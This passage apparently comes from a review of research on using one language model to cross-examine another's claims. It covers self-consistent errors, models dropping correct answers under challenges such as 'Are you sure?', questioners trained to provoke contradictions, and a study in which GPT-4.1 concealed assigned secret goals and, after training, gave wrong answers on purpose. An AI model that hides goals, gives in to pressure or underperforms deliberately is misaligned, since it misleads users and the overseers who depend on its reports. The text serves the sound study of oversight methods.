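Agreement across different tasks is not a reliable sign of truth either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write something that met a condition and then judge whether it did. For example, a model gave an instance of a medical concept and later judged whether that instance was valid. The models whose judgments matched their earlier answers more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Because this is a comparison between models, it does not show whether an inconsistent answer from any one model is more likely to be false. But it is a reason not to trust a model's claims more just because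 the model is generally consistent.

### Putting factual probes to a second model

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents CONFACTCHECK, a method that picks out the names, dates and other key facts in a text and generates a question about each. For a sentence about Argentina winning the 2022 World Cup, the questions are which tournament Argentina won in 2022, who won the World Cup that year and when Argentina won it. A model, which can be different from the one that wrote the text, answers without seeing the sentence, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the answers match the original facts. Even when an answer matches, the method marks the fact as false if the model's word probabilities suggest low confidence.

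The researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Its chance level is the share of answers that are false, whereas AUROC's is 50%. On three question sets, CONFACTCHECK scored 66% to 83% with Llama 3.1 8B and 71% to 84% with Qwen2.5 7B. The paper does not give the shares of false answers for these two models. It does give them for three Phi-3 models, and with those the method scored only 4 to 17 points above chance.

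CONFACTCHECK's main advantage over repetition was that it needed fewer model calls, about four for an ordinary question compared with 20. In eight comparisons with the best version of SelfCheckGPT, including those on a set of biographies, it won three, tied one and lost four. The choice of facts to ask about hardly mattered, since picking words at random changed the scores by no more than 2 points.

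Having a second model answer the probes did not help much. The table compares the scores for this method with the scores when the model that wrote the answers also answered the probes.

| Model that wrote the answers | Questions | Probed itself | Probed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebQA | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQ | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WebQA | 71% | 70% |

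The second model was better only once, by one point. These models are about the same size, so neither was likely to have learned many facts that the other had not. The scores also combine self-consistent errors with other errors. A second model could catch more of the self-consistent errors and still do no better overall if it contradicted more true answers because it lacked the relevant facts.

The probes can also create false alarms. In the World Cup example, the model listed Argentina's wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the method counted this as a mismatch with "2022", although both answers are correct. In another case, an answer correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but gave the wrong construction date, 1952, and the method flagged the whole answer because of that date. A cross-examiner that judges a single claim would have to decide whether a mistake about a side detail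 counts against that claim.

### When a second model helps

Tan and colleagues had more success with a second model because they used its internal states instead of its answers. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe scores that answer from the second model's internal states. Combining this score with the one from the first model's probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors by 6 to 8 points, as the earlier table shows.

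The size of the second model mattered most. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, a probe of that model's own internal states scored 82.5%. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this only to 83.6% or 84.5%, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 87.9%. A probe of Llama's states alone scored 87.4%, so including the first model's states added only 0.5 points. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination used only the second model's states.

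This method needs labelled training data and access to the second model's internal states, and it involves no questioning. It suggests that a larger examiner from another model family may be able to recognise a stable falsehood on reading it. It does not show that the examiner would report the falsehood in its verdict, or that questioning would help it do so.

The idea also depends on the two models making different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But this figure counts only cases where Llama repeated the mistake just as consistently, and Llama is five times the size of Qwen.

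Other studies found much more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least for the smaller models in each family.

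How often two models give the same wrong answer varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, counting only cases where at least one model was wrong. In four example pairs, the share of these cases in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap between models built on the same base architecture, so an examiner with a different brand name may still share the other model's errors. Anyone choosing an examiner could first measure the overlap on questions with known answers.

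Even an examiner that makes different errors from the examinee needs some knowledge of the subject. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research by Norman and colleagues in which models judging answers without a reference agreed with human experts mainly on questions the models could answer themselves. An examiner that can answer the question correctly can reject a stable falsehood without questioning the examinee. Questioning matters more when the examiner can't, but a false claim that fits everything else the examinee says then leaves no contradiction to detect.

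## Questioning that turns correct answers into wrong ones

Questioning can lead the examinee to abandon a true claim, as happened with GPT-3's claim about Cristiano Ronaldo. The examiner then finds a contradiction that its own questions produced. The opposite failure occurs when a false claim survives questioning because the examinee never contradicts it.

When questioning leads a model to contradict its own correct answers, the harm goes beyond the loss of a few true claims, because contradictions in general become weaker evidence of error. Measuring the damage requires both the rate at which right answers change under questioning and the rate at which wrong answers do. Many studies report only the rate for right answers.

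### Answers that changed after "Are you sure?"

The effect was already strong in 2023, when Xie, Wang and colleagues challenged ChatGPT on questions it had just answered correctly (*Ask Again, Then Fail*). They used three kinds of follow-up from classroom teaching: a closed one asks "Are you sure?", an open one disagrees and tells the model to think again, and a leading one proposes a wrong answer and asks what the model thinks. The table shows the percentage of its correct answers that ChatGPT lost on five of the eight question sets.

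| Questions | Closed | Open | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems) | 1 | 2 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16 | 67 | 93 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 18 | 53 | 95 |
| StrategyQA (true-or-false questions) | 67 | 63 | 77 |
| Coin-flip puzzles | 65 | 91 | 68 |

After "Are you sure?", ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 22.0% on StrategyQA and from 49.2% to 17.2% on the coin-flip puzzles, a loss of about two thirds of its right answers on each. The paper's introduction gives these drops as 44% and 32%, which understates the effect because those figures are percentage points.

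ChatGPT sometimes withdrew a correct answer without switching to the opposite one. When asked whether Phileas Fogg's trip around the world would have been difficult to complete during the reign of Pope John Paul I, it correctly said yes, since the trip took 80 days and the pope reigned for 33. When asked if it was sure, it apologised and said it could not see what connected the trip to the pope. An examiner could easily mistake that reply for a sign that the first answer was a guess.

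Errors accumulated when Xie and colleagues used all three challenges in a row on MMLU. ChatGPT had lost 18% of its right answers after the first, 61% after the second and 94% after the third. GPT-4 was steadier, but in a small test with 100 questions per set, "Are you sure?" still made it lose 31% of its right answers on StrategyQA and 34% on the coin flips, though only 2% on arithmetic.

The researchers also challenged some wrong answers, and ChatGPT corrected 27% of those on StrategyQA. If it changed no other wrong answers, it changed right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing ChatGPT change an answer would then lower the estimated chance that the first answer was wrong from 33% to 17%. This comparison is rough because it leaves out wrong answers that ChatGPT withdrew without correcting, and the paper does not report which follow-up produced the 27%. On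 the factual questions in LM vs LM, asking "Are you sure?" did help distinguish ChatGPT's true claims from its false ones, but only slightly.

### Results for models of 2024 to 2026

In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) extended the test to eight kinds of challenge and six models from 2024 and early 2025. They kept the three follow-ups from 2023 and added an emotional appeal, an insult, a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagree, and a message that appears to agree with the model but names a wrong answer. The questions were multiple-choice. One experiment repeated the same challenge eight times, and the other used all eight in random order.

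Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the same challenge was repeated. It fell more when the challenges varied, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Max. Cross-examination is closer to the experiment with varied challenges, because an examiner seldom repeats a question word for word.

A model's accuracy before the challenges was a poor guide to its steadiness. Claude began with the highest accuracy, 85%, but averaged 63% over the eight rounds. GPT-4o began at 78% and averaged 71%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 65% to 42%. To capture when answers changed, Li and colleagues also defined a score that gives early rounds more weight:

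score = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + s₈γ⁸

Here s₀ is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s₁, s₂ and so on score the answer after each challenge in the same way. The weight γ must be below ½ so that each round counts for more than all later rounds combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that is right at first and after the first challenge, but wrong in every later round, scores 1.40. A model that is right at first, wrong after the first challenge, and right in the seven remaining rounds scores 1.27. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 1.69, and Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest, 1.25. Early rounds matter most for cross-examination too, since the examinations in LM vs LM averaged fewer than two rounds of follow-up questions.

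*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) likewise found that some models abandon correct answers to reasoning and mathematics questions while others keep them, and that accuracy alone does not explain the difference.

In all these tests, the challenge was a social signal because someone seemed to disagree. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that signal in *Who Flips?*. They had each model write arguments for the wrong options of MMLU questions. The model then answered the question in a new conversation, and if it was right, they showed it an argument for a wrong option without saying who disagreed. They repeated the test, this time telling the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The table shows the percentage of right answers that changed.

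| Model | Source not given | Described as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |

The researchers turned reasoning modes off, so the same models may change fewer correct answers in normal use. Still, even GPT-5.1 changed nearly a quarter of its correct answers after one bad argument. A system that treats any revised answer as a sign of doubt, as prover-verifier deliberation does, would withhold those answers.

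The right-hand column shows that every model changed its answer more often when the argument appeared to be its own. This is a risk for cross-examination, where examiners commonly confront the examinee with its own earlier words. If an examiner quotes a mistaken earlier reply, the examinee may agree with the mistake.

The share of right answers that changed also varied widely by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 21% in elementary mathematics, 63% in a category called global facts and 81% in moral disputes. A model can recalculate a sum but has no similar way to recheck a remembered fact.

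A strong examiner may also be better at persuading a model to abandon a correct answer. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument for a wrong answer that swayed the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24% of the selected arguments, more than any other model. It had been instructed to argue for wrong answers, but an examiner that is itself mistaken could be just as persuasive. Evaluating an examiner requires knowing how often it corrects wrong answers as well as how often it overturns correct ones, and the study tested only the second.

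### Rewarding an examiner for contradictions

Developers can also train a model to cause such reversals in another model. To find weaknesses that fixed tests miss, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, rewarded small questioner models whenever another model wrongly took back a correct answer. The questioners succeeded in about 45% of cases on average across five target models, taking the better of two versions for each target. A fixed set of challenges from 2024 succeeded in at most 1.4% of cases on four of the five targets. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same 73 questions, so the rate on new questions could be lower.

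In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. When questioned, it first maintained this answer, then switched to Alexander Zverev and supplied the score of a final that Zverev never played. The two answers contradict each other, and the invented score appears to support the second. An examiner that trusted the second answer would reject a true claim.

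The questioner in that study had four billion parameters, fewer than any of its targets, so learning to cause contradictions does not take a very capable model. A developer who wanted a better cross-examiner might reward it for the number of contradictions it finds, since they are its main evidence. That reward would favour an examiner that pressures the examinee into contradicting itself over one that asks informative questions. LM vs LM and PICon used existing models without such training.

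In the earlier invented set of 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, a careful examiner found contradictions for 60% of the false claims and 15% of the true ones, or 285 in all. A more forceful examiner might find them for 90% of the false claims and 70% of the true ones, or 270 + 490 = 760 in all, and earn a much larger reward. But only 36% of the claims with contradictions would then be false, compared with 63% for the careful examiner and 30% of all claims.

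Rewarding correct verdicts instead ranks the careful examiner first. If both examiners reject a claim exactly when they find a contradiction, the careful one judges 775 claims correctly and the forceful one 480. To use this reward, the developer needs claims already known to be true or false, including some true ones. If the training set contained only false claims, the forceful examiner would score higher, because its recall is 90% and the careful examiner's is 60%.

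### False findings from a second round of checking

Pressure to find errors can also distort the checker's own judgement. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In the basic version, the model reviewed each piece once. In another version, the model wrote questions after its first review, a separate session answered them, and the model reviewed the piece again with those answers.

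| Reviews | True findings per piece | False findings per piece | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Two, with questions and answers between them | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Two, the second without any earlier material | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

This was document review, not the questioning of an examinee about its own claim, and the reviewer could report as many errors as it liked. A cross-examiner that gives one verdict on one claim has less room to invent problems. The result is still relevant, because it shows what an extra round can cost when a model's task is to find fault. Each additional true finding came with more than eight additional false ones. (The paper's text says four or five, but its own counts do not support that.)

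Song suggests that asking for a second review amounts to asking for new findings, and that the model makes them up once it has reported the errors it can detect. In half of the 30 pieces, the question-and-answer round uncovered no new planted error. In a pilot, the reviewer also began to criticise the answers to its questions instead of the document. Telling it to ignore faults in the answers lowered the false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

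The F1 scores also penalise a reviewer for reporting the same error twice, which happened more often with two reviews. Without that penalty, the average counts give an F1 of about 41% for one review and 37% for two reviews with questions, so one review still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

The best result, an F1 of 39.3%, came from running three separate single reviews and keeping only the findings that at least two agreed on. In LM vs LM, too, a vote over three examinations helped more than follow-up questions did. But the follow-up questions there still helped a little and seemed to clear some true claims of suspicion, so extra rounds don't always do harm. An examiner that can use its next question to resolve a doubt has a different task from a reviewer that must report more errors.

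### Neutral wording

Asking about an answer without implying that it is wrong can make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer, but the effect depends on the model. Xie and colleagues compared "Are you sure?" with "Do you think the answer is correct?". The second wording cut the share of correct answers that ChatGPT changed to wrong ones from 18% to 4% on MMLU, but only from 67% to 59% on StrategyQA. That share rose from 43% to 76% for the open model Vicuna-13B on StrategyQA, and from under 1% to 16% for Google's PaLM 2 on CommonsenseQA.

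A friendly tone does not reliably protect correct answers either. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was talking to a friendly user, its average accuracy under challenge was 64%, compared with 71% when they did not describe the user. No wording has proved safe for every model, so developers would have to test an examiner's questions on true claims made by the particular model being examined.

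Telling the model to think step by step helped more consistently. Xie and colleagues added this instruction to both the original question and the challenge. Averaged over three wordings, ChatGPT's losses fell from 67% to 8% on arithmetic problems with leading questions, from 56% to 24% on StrategyQA with closed questions, and from 94% to 58% on the coin flips with open questions.

### Asking again in a new conversation

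When the examiner asks its questions in a separate conversation, the examinee has no earlier answer to retract under pressure. A question that suggests a wrong answer could still mislead the examinee.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested new conversations for a related purpose, recovering an answer after the examinee has given in. They chose facts that a model had stated correctly when asked in two different wordings. They then pressed a false alternative on it for up to four turns, from a plain contradiction to an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the falsehood in 96% of cases, Qwen 3.5 4B in 83% and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55%.

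When the researchers asked Llama again in the same conversation, it gave the right answer in only 8.0% of the cases where it had given in, compared with 89.0% in a new conversation. Part of that gap may come from wording, because in the new conversation the researchers also told the model to answer from its own knowledge. In a smaller test that kept the final question the same, Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history and 42 of 46 with a neutral one, so the history itself lowered its accuracy.

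Qwen 3.5 4B usually returned to the right answer even in the same conversation, doing so in 93% of cases, compared with 97% in a new one. Starting a new conversation did not generally help six larger models accessed through online services. Of 87 right answers that these models had abandoned, they returned to 79 in the same conversation and 75 in a new one.

An examiner could therefore ask again whenever the examinee changes its answer, and treat a return to the first answer as a sign that pressure caused the change. This use of the results is plausible, but Dutta and colleagues included only facts that the models knew. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood might return to it just as reliably.

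### Training the examinee

Developers can also train models to keep right answers, but a model that became equally likely to keep wrong ones would be harder to examine. Xie and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on conversations in which a model keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones. On challenges with new wordings, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 55% to 22%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 16% to 27%. Training can therefore improve both rates at once, at least in a small model that was very unstable before training.

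Another approach is to train a model to say truthfully whether its last answer was right. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this with GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*, using 770 short examples. Each of 385 school-level questions appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly in both cases.

The trained model judged right and wrong answers to new questions with 96% accuracy, compared with apparently 99% for the untrained model. The training did improve a different kind of honesty. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 secret goals, told it to conceal them, and later asked whether it had any. The untrained model always denied it, which gave an F1 score of 0 for detecting secret goals, while the trained model's answers gave an F1 of 98%. However, the training also taught the model to give wrong answers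 on purpose, which it did for 39% of the new school-level questions, and made it less likely to follow a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's.

The more important finding for cross-examination is that such reports track the model's beliefs rather than the facts. The researchers repeated the training with hard questions on which GPT-4.1 confidently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the gain in honesty disappeared when they trained it to report according to the correct answers, but much of the gain returned when they trained it to report according to its own mistaken beliefs. Training a model to report its beliefs would therefore help an examiner find claims that the model doubts, but not falsehoods that it has learned as fact. The researchers asked about earlier answers only in neutral terms, so they did not show that the trained model would keep a right answer when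 an examiner insisted that the answer was wrong.
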